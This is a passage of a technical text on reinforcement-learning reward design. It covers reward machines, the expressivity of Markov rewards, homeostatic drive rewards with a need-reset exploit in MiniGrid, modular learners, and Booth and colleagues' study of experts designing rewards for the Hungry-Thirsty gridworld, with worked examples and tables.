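Hierarchical learners, which learn a separate policy for each subgoal, settled on worse routes. They go to the nearest coffee machine even when a more distant one is closer to the office, the same mistake that a one-time coffee bonus caused earlier.

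The 2018 plots make that mistake look large because they show discounted returns. In an example from the 2020 paper, a policy that takes 104 steps instead of 100 scores 0.66 of the best return at γ = 0.9 and 0.41 at γ = 0.8, but its average reward per step is 0.96 of the best. The 2020 paper uses average reward per step, over 60 trials, and finds the same order of methods. The hierarchical learner improves fastest at first, but CRM overtakes it and reaches the optimal policies. Shaping helps Q-learning and CRM but makes the hierarchical learner worse.

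The extra corrections take computing time. The table gives average running times in seconds.

| Method | Coffee and mail only | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on pairs | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Q-learning with shaping | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| CRM | 11.9 | 32.1 |
| Hierarchical | 16.1 | 38.6 |

This tradeoff is worthwhile if steps in the environment are hard to collect, as they are for a robot, but not if a simulator can produce them with almost no effort. The advantage in steps was much larger in a Minecraft-like gridworld with ten tasks, where rewards were rarer. It shrinks when the imagined steps add no new information. Outside gridworlds, CRM helped only a little, and unreliably, on a task where a simulated robot had to pass five points on a line and earned its large reward only at the last.

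In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, the agent models how moves change its position separately from the reward machine, which it already has, and then combines the two. The paper reports that the agent needs much less experience on office tasks this way. The longest task is to patrol four places, collect mail and coffee in either order, and then go to the office.

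### Tasks that no reward on the given states can express

The coffee task in the three-cell office failed because a cell is too poor a description of the situation. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask more generally which tasks a designer can express through a reward on a given set of states. They consider three meanings of "task":

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal while every other policy is worse
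- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning runs of a fixed length.

A reward expresses the task if the returns from the starting state satisfy these requirements. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three meanings, some task in some environment has no such reward. Fetching coffee exactly once in the three-cell office is an example for the third meaning, because any reward that ranks one visit above none also ranks two above one.

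For sets of policies, their simplest example is "always move in the same direction", where the agent may choose the direction. Suppose sailing clockwise and sailing counter-clockwise are both optimal on the ring from the boat race. Both policies pass through every cell, so both moves must be optimal in every cell. Any mixture of them is then optimal too, including stepping back and forth between two cells. For instance, with a reward of 1 per move and γ = 0.9, laps in either direction and stepping back and forth are all worth 10.

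Another of their examples has two states and two actions, 1 and 2, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Write 12 for the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. The acceptable policies are 12 and 21. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does, as in an environment from *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The return is then a part that depends only on the action in the first state plus a part that depends only on the action in the second. So for any reward,

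V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22),

and the two acceptable policies can't both beat the other two.

Abel and colleagues also allow a looser requirement, under which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. A reward can meet this requirement when 11, 12 and 21 are all acceptable, because a small penalty for action 2 in both states puts 22 last. If only 12 and 21 are acceptable, no reward can meet it, because the equation prevents both from having higher returns than 11 and 22.

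One of their counterexamples is less convincing. In it, one policy is acceptable and another is not, although they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two, but they produce identical behaviour, so it is hard to see why a designer would care. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats preferences between policies as preferences between the outcomes they produce, so these two must rank equally.

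### The test, by hand

Whether a reward exists is a question that a linear programme can answer, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For a set of acceptable policies, the method of Abel and colleagues has three steps:

1. Compute the discounted visits for each acceptable policy, and for each unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.
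2. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and each of the others to have a return at least ε lower. These conditions are linear in the rewards.
3. Make ε as large as possible. If the result is positive, the rewards express the task, and if not, no reward does.

In the two-state example, 11 and 22 each differ from an acceptable policy in one action. If both acceptable policies have return G, then V(11) and V(22) are each at most G − ε, so their sum is at most 2G − 2ε. But by the equation above, their sum is 2G, so ε can't be positive, and the test correctly returns that no reward exists.

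Abel and colleagues ran the test on 200 random sets of policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Almost every setting included sets that no reward could express, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The problem therefore extends beyond contrived examples, although a designer's real wishes are presumably less arbitrary than random sets.

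They also used the programme to design a reward for a four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, where only two very cautious policies were acceptable. With the designed reward, Q-learning quickly found one of them. With the usual rewards of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its final policy did not quite match either, because those rewards favour somewhat different policies.

### What a larger state changes

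For the two-state task, it is enough for the reward machine to remember the last action and give 1 whenever the next action differs from it. At γ = 0.9, policies 12 and 21 then return 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while 11 and 22 return 0. On the ring, the designer can give 1 whenever the agent repeats its last direction, which makes laps worth 9 and stepping back and forth worth 0. The 2023 paper on objective-specification formalisms proves that reward machines can induce an ordering of the two-state environment's policies that no Markov reward on the two states can.

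Recording the whole history would remove such obstacles in principle, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a learner would rarely see the same one twice. A useful machine keeps only the distinctions that matter, and its designer has to know which ones do.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) keeps the states unchanged and uses several reward numbers per step. It shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some such reward characterises it. In the two-state example, one number could count uses of action 1 and the other uses of action 2. Both discounted totals are above 4.7 under policies 12 and 21, while one of them is 0 under 11 and 22. The agent then has to meet a target for each total instead of maximising a single return.

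The designer also needs to know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward suits them all. A designer who can list the possible environments can use the linear programme to find a common reward or show that none exists.

A reward machine also needs someone to write the labelling function and sensors that detect the events. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the sensors never fail. If a sensor misses the coffee pickup, the machine stays in u₀ and the agent goes back for coffee it already has. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses this problem. A reward machine also doesn't protect against events that the designer forgot. If it has no transition for breaking decorations, an agent following the optimal policy walks through them whenever that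 is the shortest route.

### Inferring the machine from behaviour

Writing a machine by hand is laborious, so several researchers try to recover one from an expert who already does the task. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, use only the expert's actions and the events before each one. They assume the expert usually picks high-value actions but sometimes errs. Their search starts from a random machine and repeatedly changes some of its transitions and rewards. It tends to keep changes that make the expert's behaviour more probable, and it favours simple machines. They then compute an optimal policy for the inferred machine and measure the true reward that policy earns per run.

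| Board | Nodes | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a charger, avoid lava, dry off after water | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee, avoid decorations | 3 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Same, with weak coffee worth 1 and strong worth 2 | 4 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent can beat the expert because the expert makes mistakes on purpose, while the agent fully optimises what it has inferred. With two kinds of coffee, it delivered the strong one every time. On the simpler coffee board it earned 0.68, while a delivery in every run would earn 1. Either unreliable movement or an error in the inferred machine could explain the gap. The method is also told the number of nodes, the possible reward values and the events in advance, which helps it considerably.

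Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, need only an upper limit on the number of nodes in the reward machine. If the agent acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. In the three-cell office, the agent turns left in the hall before visiting the coffee machine and turns right afterwards, so the reward machine must have at least two nodes. A solver looks for the smallest machine that separates all such pairs of histories, and inverse reinforcement learning then fills in the rewards.

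They prove that histories as long as the number of cells times the square of the largest possible number of nodes are always sufficient. For a four-by-four board with a patrol of four rooms, that is 16 × 4² = 256 events, but six were enough in practice. The solver found six machines, all identical to the true one except for the names of three nodes.

The machine's rewards remain ambiguous in the same way as ordinary rewards, and sometimes its structure does too. In a block-stacking task, the agent received a reward of 1 on every step after succeeding and 0 on every step after passing through a forbidden arrangement. Its actions could no longer affect the reward in either case, so it acted at random in both, and its behaviour didn't show which was the success. More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted the observations. When limited to three nodes, the solver found only one machine,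 up to renaming. This machine was simpler than the true one but explained the behaviour just as well.

All these methods are given the labels that mark cells as coffee, mail or office. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer the labels together with the machine from the sequence of cells and the agent's choices. The same bound on the length of histories holds. Going through every path of 256 moves is infeasible, so they also give a version in which the learner queries how the agent would act after selected extensions of the paths already observed, and they demonstrate it on several gridworlds.

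## Several bodily needs at once: rewards for reducing a deficit

In Hungry-Thirsty, hunger and thirst are each either present or absent. An animal's needs come in degrees, and whether it should look for water or food depends on how thirsty it is compared with how hungry. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a reward for needs of this kind. Each need i has a level hᵢ, such as the amount of sugar in the blood, and a set point hᵢ*, which is the ideal level. The drive D measures how far all the levels together are from their set points:

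D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the list of levels, and n and m are constants. The reward for a step that changes the levels from H to H′ is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H′)

This is a homeostatic reward, named after homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal state. The table shows the reward for one unit of food when n = 4 and m = 2, which makes D the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deficits.

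| Hunger | Thirst | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 9.85 | 5.66 | 4.19 |
| 3 | 4 | 18.36 | 16.49 | 1.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same unit of food is worth five times as much at a hunger of 3 as at a hunger of 1. This happens whenever n is larger than m. With a single need and n = m, the drive is just the deficit, and a unit of food is worth 1 however hungry the agent is. Thirst lowers the value of food, which requires m to be above 1. In the fourth row, a unit of water would be worth 5.63, so drinking brings more relief than eating. In the last row the agent eats when it isn't hungry, overshoots the set point and loses reward. (Keramati and Gutkin describe m = n = 1 as Euclidean distance. That choice gives the sum of the deficits, and Euclidean distance needs m = n = 2.)

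The reward also makes the agent risk-averse. At a hunger of 3 and no thirst, a guaranteed unit of food earns a reward of 5. Two units would earn 8, so an even chance of two units or nothing earns 4 on average.

### Why a rising deficit has to cost something

The formula gives a negative reward when a need grows. Without that part, if only relief were rewarded, the optimal policy would be to stay hungry. An agent that eats whenever its hunger reaches 1 would receive a reward of 1 per unit of food, while an agent that lets its hunger reach 3, eats one unit and waits for it to reach 3 again would receive 5 per unit. With the full formula, the rise from 2 to 3 gives a reward of −5, which cancels the 5 received for eating.

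A bonus for each meal causes a milder problem. Keramati and Gutkin add such a bonus, T, to model overeating of very tasty food. If the drive is the square of a single deficit and a meal provides K units, the bonus changes a meal's reward as much as raising the set point by T/(2K) would. With K = 1 and T = 2, that is a rise of one unit, and in their simulations the agent settles above the real set point.

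### Relief and penalty

A designer could also skip relief altogether and charge the agent for its remaining deficit, −D(H′), on every step. This looks like a different reward, but shaping with a potential turns one into the other. Take Φ = D and add the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for relief. Writing D and D′ for the drive before and after the step, the total is

D − D′ + γD′ − D = −(1 − γ)D′.

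Neither shaping nor multiplying the reward by the positive number 1 − γ changes the optimal policies, so rewarding relief and penalising deficit have the same optimal policies when γ is below 1. This holds for any choice of n and m.

Keramati and Gutkin reach the same result by adding up the rewards along a run that starts with drive D₀:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

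The run with the smallest discounted drive has the largest discounted relief. The proof covers runs that end at the set point, where the drive D is 0, so the final potential is zero, as the shaping theorem requires.

Suppose an agent with a hunger of 3 can eat three units in a row, starting either immediately or after waiting two steps, and its hunger doesn't grow meanwhile.

| | Eat at once | Wait two steps first |
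|---|---|---|
| Drive after each step | 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 9, 4, 1, 0 |
| Return for relief, γ = 0.9 | 8.51 | 6.89 |
| Return for penalty, γ = 0.9 | −4.90 | −21.07 |
| Return for relief, γ = 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Return for penalty, γ = 1 | −5 | −23 |

At γ = 0.9, eating immediately earns a higher return under both rewards. The difference in return between the plans is ten times as large under the penalty, because 1/(1 − γ) is 10.

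The equivalence fails at γ = 1. The factor 1 − γ is zero, so the shaped reward is zero on every step, and the return for relief depends only on the drive at the start and end. Every plan that ends at the set point has a return of 9, however long the agent starves on the way. Long-run average reward has the same problem, because average relief is zero for any policy that keeps the drive within limits, even one that keeps the agent permanently close to starvation. Under the penalty, eating early still gives a higher return. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an agent with a homeostatic reward has to discount the future to stay healthy, and they offer this as a reason why animals discount it.

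The two rewards can also lead to different learning when γ is below 1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a Q-learner trained on the penalty −(1 − γ)D′ with initial estimates of zero behaves like one trained on relief with initial estimates of D. The return from relief can't exceed D, the drive at the start, so these initial estimates are high enough to make the agent explore.

### A button that resets the needs

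Relief can't add up to more than the starting drive, which might make a homeostatic reward seem safe to add to a task's own reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this in MiniGrid, a library of small gridworlds. In the main task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three artificial needs, which were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at D₀ = 0.75. In some runs, the agent also had an action that set all three needs to zero.

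With this reset action, agents trained with PPO learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they learned in none of 20 runs with the reset action and in all 20 without it. The policies trained with the reset action stayed close to random.

The optimal policy does solve the task. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, from relief alone. Metoyer calculated that pressing the reset action once or twice and then taking the shortest route earned at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts per task. (The calculation assumes an agent that knows the whole board, whereas the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven area.)

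The agents probably fail because pressing reset removes the guidance the needs were meant to give. At the start, picking up the key reduces the drive by about 0.25. An agent that chooses at random among seven actions presses reset every seven steps on average, and at a growth rate of 1/160 per step, picking up the key seven steps after a reset reduces the drive by only about 0.002. The lost guidance doesn't fully explain the result, because under one training setting, agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that could reset their needs succeeded in one.

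A penalty of 0.1 per reset press restored success in every run, while a penalty of 0.01 led to success in only 3 of 20. In value iteration on a simplified board, the optimal policy stops using reset once the penalty exceeds 0.0114 when needs grow at 1/160 per step, or 0.035 when they grow at 1/40. A penalty of 0.01 is below both thresholds, so even an optimal agent would still use reset.

Some agents without the reset action collected relief another way, by dropping the key and picking it up again. This satisfied one need while the other two grew to their maximum. When needs grew at the fastest rate tested, these agents averaged a discounted return of −0.94, far below what they would have earned by solving the task.

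### One learner, or one for each need

Keramati and Gutkin combine all the needs into one drive, and a single learner maximises the resulting reward. The alternative is to give each need its own learner and combine their estimates to choose each action. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares the two on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. The agent starts in the centre and sees the resources in the three-by-three area around it, as well as its own internal level of each resource. Each level starts at 0.5, has a set point of 5 and falls by 0.004 per step. Entering a cell raises each level by the amount of that resource in the cell.

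The single learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. The modular agent had four smaller networks, with the same number of adjustable parameters in total. Each received the same input as the single learner but was rewarded only for reducing its own need's deficit. To choose a move, the agent added up the four estimates for each action and took the action with the highest sum:

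a = argmaxₐ [ Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a) + Q₄(s, a) ]

Both agents learned during a single life of 30,000 steps, with γ = 0.5, the value that worked best for the single learner. Dulberg and colleagues scored each agent by its total deviation from the four set points, averaged over the second half of its life.

Both agents began by moving at random, and the share of random moves then fell to 1%. The single learner did better the longer this reduction took, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did as well as the best single learners even when the reduction took only one step. Dulberg and colleagues explain that when one need determines the move, the learners for the other needs gain experience of places they would not have led the agent to, so the agent explores even when few of its moves are random.

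A second test fixed the fourth level at 20 halfway through the agent's life. The modular agent kept the other three levels near their set points, while the single learner's control of them got worse and did not clearly recover.

This second result may come more from the reward than from having separate learners. Dulberg and colleagues used n = 4 and m = 2. A level fixed at 20 is 15 above its set point, so it adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root in the single learner's drive. With the other two needs satisfied, reducing a hunger of 3 by one unit then lowers the drive only from 225.18 to 225.04. The single learner's reward for that food drops from 5 to 0.14, while the modular agent's food learner still gets 5. A fairer comparison would give the single learner the sum of the four separate rewards, so that a need it can't meet wouldn't shrink the rewards for meeting the others.

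The experiment also does not show whether specialised learners benefit from having fewer features to learn about, as Dulberg and colleagues expected, because all four networks received the full input. A later journal article, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), suggests that the advantages of separate learners may explain why people have long been described as having several selves. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the separate learners as competing over which action to take.

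### Standing still between food and water

Adding the estimates can go wrong even when the rewards themselves add up. Take a hall with food one step to the left and water one step to the right. The agent starts in the hall with a hunger of 1 and a thirst of 1, and neither grows. Entering the food cell removes the hunger and gives the food learner a reward of 1, and likewise for water. The doors open only outwards from the hall, and the way back from either side passes through one extra cell, so it takes two steps. The agent can also wait. With γ = 0.9, separate Q-learners arrive at these values in the hall:

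| Action | Food learner | Water learner | Sum | Best return if one plan serves both needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the food | 1 | 0.729 | 1.729 | 1.729 |
| Right, to the water | 0.729 | 1 | 1.729 | 1.729 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.556 |

Waiting has the highest sum, so the agent waits. Nothing has changed on the next step, so it waits again, and apart from occasional random moves it stays in the hall forever and earns nothing. Each learner's value for waiting is 0.9, but the food learner's value is based on going to the food next and the water learner's on going to the water next. The agent can't do both, so no plan has a return equal to the sum of 1.8.

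If the agent could walk straight back to the hall, going to the food would give a sum of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, and the agent would choose to move by only a narrow margin. More needs make the problem worse. With N resources around the hall and a direct way back, moving gives a sum of 1 + (N − 1)γ², while waiting gives Nγ. Waiting has the larger sum whenever γ is between 1/(N − 1) and 1. With four resources, that means any γ between one third and 1. At the value of 0.5 that Dulberg and colleagues used, waiting would give 2 and moving 1.75. Their agents could only move in the four directions, and their resources were spread over corners far from the start, so the experiment barely tests for this failure.

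One remedy is for each learner to estimate the values of the policy the agent actually follows, as SARSA does. If the agent always waits in the hall, both learners then value waiting at 0, and moving looks better. When the total reward is the sum of the learners' rewards, their estimates for the shared policy also sum to that policy's value. But this doesn't help with a drive with m above 1, because the reward for food then depends on thirst, and separate rewards can't reproduce that.

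### Whether one number is enough

These two designs reflect a wider dispute over whether a single reward number is enough. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, defined as a single number per step. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that animals and many artificial agents have several conflicting objectives, and that an agent should receive a vector of rewards with one entry for each objective.

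Silver and colleagues had anticipated the point about several objectives. They say a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weights can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose an agent can stay at the food, stay at the water or shuttle between them, with these average deficits:

| Policy | Hunger | Thirst | Sum of deficits | Sum of squares |
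|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the food | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Stay at the water | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Shuttle | 6 | 6 | 12 | 72 |

If hunger has weight w and thirst has weight 1 − w, shuttling has a weighted deficit of 6 for every w, while the better of the other two policies has at most 5. Shuttling is therefore not optimal for any w, although it is the only policy that keeps both deficits moderate.

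The last column shows that a penalty on the squared deficits, which is a single reward per step, still favours shuttling if the deficits stay near these averages. Homeostatic rewards work like this, because the state includes the deficits and the designer can choose how the drive combines them. The objection therefore applies to fixed weights on separate rewards, and only partly to a single reward.

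This argument is stronger when the designer cares about lifetime totals, as in the two-state task from the previous section, which two running totals could express but no single reward on the given states could. Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, such as avoiding thirst above all else and considering hunger only to break ties. They are right that no single number can represent such an ordering in general. In a finite gridworld, a large enough penalty for thirst gives the same optimal policy, but the rewards can become as extreme as those in Tiered Reward.

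Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with a vector of rewards can prepare for changes in its priorities. While following the best policy for its present goals, it can learn about other policies that it may need later. An agent that sees only the combined reward can't tell which part of it came from food, so it has to start learning again if the designer decides that food matters less. A homeostatic reward handles some changes in priorities, because food automatically matters less to an agent that has just eaten. It doesn't handle changes to the set points or the drive formula unless the designer includes those in the state too.

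Their biological argument is weaker, because a single drive can rise steeply with pain and slowly with hunger, and an agent that minimises it will attend to the pain first. They argue that one signal couldn't combine the two, since pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. Their better point is the distinction between evolution, which selects for reproduction alone, and the animal, which has many drives and need not represent reproduction as a goal. Singh and colleagues' search for rewards relies on the same distinction.

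Each side also claims to have the more general theory. Silver and colleagues regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and expect a solution to the general problem of maximising reward to cover them. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry. A single reward can be written that way, but a vector alone doesn't determine what the agent should do when food and water lie in opposite directions. Someone still has to specify how much thirst the agent should accept to get a meal, either in the reward or in the rule that chooses between policies.

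## Experts writing rewards for the food-and-water grid

The reward's designer has to decide how much thirst the agent should accept to get a meal, and most designers decide by trial and error. Booth and colleagues asked 24 practitioners about the last reward they had designed. Twenty-two had refined it by training an agent, looking at the result and changing the reward, and seven had caught their agent exploiting a loophole.

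Trial and error can produce a reward that works only for the learner used to test it, or one that doesn't encode the task. Booth and colleagues studied both problems in Hungry-Thirsty, first in computer experiments and then in a study with people.

### Rewards that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues use "learning context" for the combination of an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward r₁ is overfit to a context D₁ if some other reward r₂ does worse than r₁ in D₁ but better on average over a wider range of contexts D:

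𝔼[M | r₁, D₁] > 𝔼[M | r₂, D₁] and 𝔼[M | r₁, D] < 𝔼[M | r₂, D]

M is the task metric, here the number of steps on which the agent is sated. The term "overfitting" comes from supervised learning, where it describes a model that fits its training data closely but predicts new data badly.

For the first experiment, they filled the four places of the reward vector with nine values between −1 and 1, which makes 6,561 vectors. They dropped vectors that give the agent no reason to eat, which left 5,196. Their stated rule would leave only 3,996, so their program presumably used a looser one. For each remaining vector, they trained ten Q-learners over 2,000 runs and counted the sated steps throughout training. They did this with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 and learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25.

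A second experiment compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks: PPO, A2C and DDQN, a variant of the deep Q-network. These three take minutes to train, so Booth and colleagues used only 107 vectors, all written by participants in their user study and all valid when food and water are close together. Training lasted 5,000 runs.

They then retrained agents on the vectors whose scores differed most between contexts, 1,000 times for Q-learning and 30 times for the other algorithms. The table lists four of these vectors. Its averages are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

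| Reward vector | Sated steps per run in one context | Sated steps per run in another |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 6 (γ = 0.99) | 47 (γ = 0.8) |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 50 (γ = 0.99) | 5 (γ = 0.5) |
| [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 14 (learning rate 0.25) | 39 (learning rate 0.05) |
| [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] | 28 (DDQN) | 3 (A2C) |

The first two rows probably have different causes. The vector [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] is [0, 0, 0, 1.1] with 1 subtracted from every entry, so shuttling is optimal at any discount factor and the difference must arise during learning. If the agent's estimates start near zero, then by Wiewiora's equivalence it behaves as if it were learning from [0, 0, 0, 1.1] with estimates starting near 100 at γ = 0.99, but near 5 at γ = 0.8. A start of 100 is about twice what the best policy can earn even when food and water are close, so the agent spends much of its training lowering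 its estimates for every action.

In the second row, the discount factor changes the optimal policy. Under [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], a hungry agent is penalized more when it isn't thirsty than when it is. Suppose a thirsty agent is at the water, with the food three moves away and γ = 0.5. Compared with staying thirsty, drinking and then going to the food adds penalties with a discounted total of 0.087 before the first meal, while the meals add only 0.050. The optimal policy is never to drink, so the reward no longer encodes the task, and even a perfect learner would do badly. Booth and colleagues treat the discount factor as a setting of the learner because practitioners choose it as one, but they acknowledge that it is formally part of the environment.

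### Ranking 5,196 rewards twice

To see how common such reversals are, Booth and colleagues ranked all the vectors by score in each context and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, τ. This looks at every pair of rewards. A pair is concordant if both contexts put the same reward first, and discordant if they disagree. Without ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

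If three rewards rank A, B, C in one context and A, C, B in another, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = 1/3. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Booth and colleagues use τ_b, a version that corrects for ties. The last column below ignores ties.

| Contexts compared | Number of rewards | τ_b | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
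| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

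On these figures, knowing which of two rewards works better at γ = 0.99 barely helps predict which works better at γ = 0.8. But part of the disagreement must be noise, because each score is an average over ten agents, and agents trained on the same reward can differ widely. Booth and colleagues don't report the natural baseline, which is the correlation between scores from two separate batches of ten agents in the same context.

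A follow-up test by Booth and colleagues shows how much luck can matter. Their search had found [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] to be the best vector at γ = 0.99 and [−1, −1, 0, 1] the best at γ = 0.5. When each was tested with 1,000 new agents, the first averaged 49 sated steps per run at γ = 0.99 and the second 30. At γ = 0.5, where the second had won the search, the first was slightly ahead, at 50.3 to 49.4. The first also beat the supposed winner at γ = 0.8, by 54 to 44. Booth and colleagues report that the winner in one context beat the top rewards from another in 16 of 18 comparisons. The results at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8 were the two exceptions.

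The vector that performed well at all three discount factors is the sparse reward multiplied by 0.55, with 0.05 subtracted. It gives no extra reward for drinking. But at the higher learning rate, it averaged only 27 sated steps, compared with 38 for [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05]. The sparse reward itself was the best of the 107 vectors for both PPO and A2C, while [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] was the best for DDQN.

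A reward can clearly be overfit, although it may happen less often than the correlations suggest. This matters for research that compares algorithms. Suppose someone tunes a reward while using a new algorithm, then removes one of the algorithm's components to see whether it helped. If performance drops, the component may be useful, or the reward may just have been tuned to the version that included it.

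### Thirty people with an hour each

For the user study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities: a postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven undergraduates. To count as an expert, a participant needed to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth.

Each participant had an hour to choose a reward vector, an algorithm and its settings. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. They had to train at least three agents, though they could train the same one three times. The ten best submissions earned $10 on top of the $40 fee. The first 12 participants worked on the six-by-six board but struggled, so the other 18 got the four-by-four board.

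During training, the software showed participants the task metric (the number of sated steps in each run), the return under their own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time. They could have submitted the sparse reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it, yet 97% (all but one) shaped the reward. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two kept their first.

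This was fairly reasonable, because the right changes to the reward do speed up learning, but subtracting a constant would have done so without the risk of changing the optimal policy.

### The validity test

Booth and colleagues used value iteration to find a policy for each submitted reward, with the participant's own discount factor, and one for the sparse reward, with γ = 0.99. A submitted reward was valid for a layout if the two policies averaged the same number of sated steps over 100 runs, and it encoded the task if it was valid in every layout.

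| Board | Valid with food and water close together | Valid with them as far apart as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Six by six | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Four by four | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The test uses the discount factor each participant chose, so some of these failures may come from a small discount factor, which favours staying at the water.

The inequality for shuttling can be checked by hand. The table shows the results for the reward vectors of three participants, whom Booth and colleagues call P23, P25 and P28. Shuttling is better than staying at the water if the first number is larger than the second.

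| Participant and vector | Food 3 moves away | Food 9 moves away |
|---|---|---|
| P23: [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] | 6.78 against 5.14 | 3.34 against 5.31 |
| P25: [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] | 3.32 against 3.08 | −3.39 against 3.18 |
| P28: [−1, −0.05, −0.25, 1] | 3.40 against −0.51 | −3.35 against −0.53 |

The result for P23 matches the paper. Booth and colleagues call P25's vector invalid and say that its optimal policy is to keep drinking forever, but they don't mention a layout. The inequality gives the same result when the food is nine moves away. When the food is three moves away, shuttling is slightly better, averaging a reward of 0.318 per step against 0.3 for staying at the water.

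The margin is so small that details can change the outcome. If a meal fails when the agent becomes thirsty on the same step, which would explain Muslimani and colleagues' optimal score, the left side drops to 2.85 and the agent should stay at the water even in the near layout. Under the original rules, the vector still passes with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 but fails at γ = 0.9. Booth and colleagues may therefore be right about both layouts, depending on how their program orders events and on P25's discount factor.

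P28's vector gives no positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet it fails in the far layout too. As with [−1, 0, 1, 1], the agent avoids the penalty for being hungry and thirsty by never leaving the water.

Participants who tested their rewards by training an agent could easily miss these failures. The software drew a new layout for each training run, and food and water are in adjacent corners in eight of the twelve layouts, so someone who trained only one agent on their final reward had a two-in-three chance of not seeing how it behaved with food and water in opposite corners. Random layouts also make scores hard to compare. Even with the best policy, an agent eats less than half as much in the far layout as in the near one, so a low score might be due to the layout instead of the reward.

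### Ranking conditions by how good they are

To find out why so many rewards failed, Booth and colleagues analysed what the participants had said. They summarised each statement, producing 990 summaries, and grouped these into 212 narrow themes and then ten broad ones. The most informative pattern was that 83% of participants chose rewards by judging how good each condition was. P25, for example, gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best condition, and −1 to being both, the worst. P25 placed the other two in between, with being only hungry above being only thirsty.

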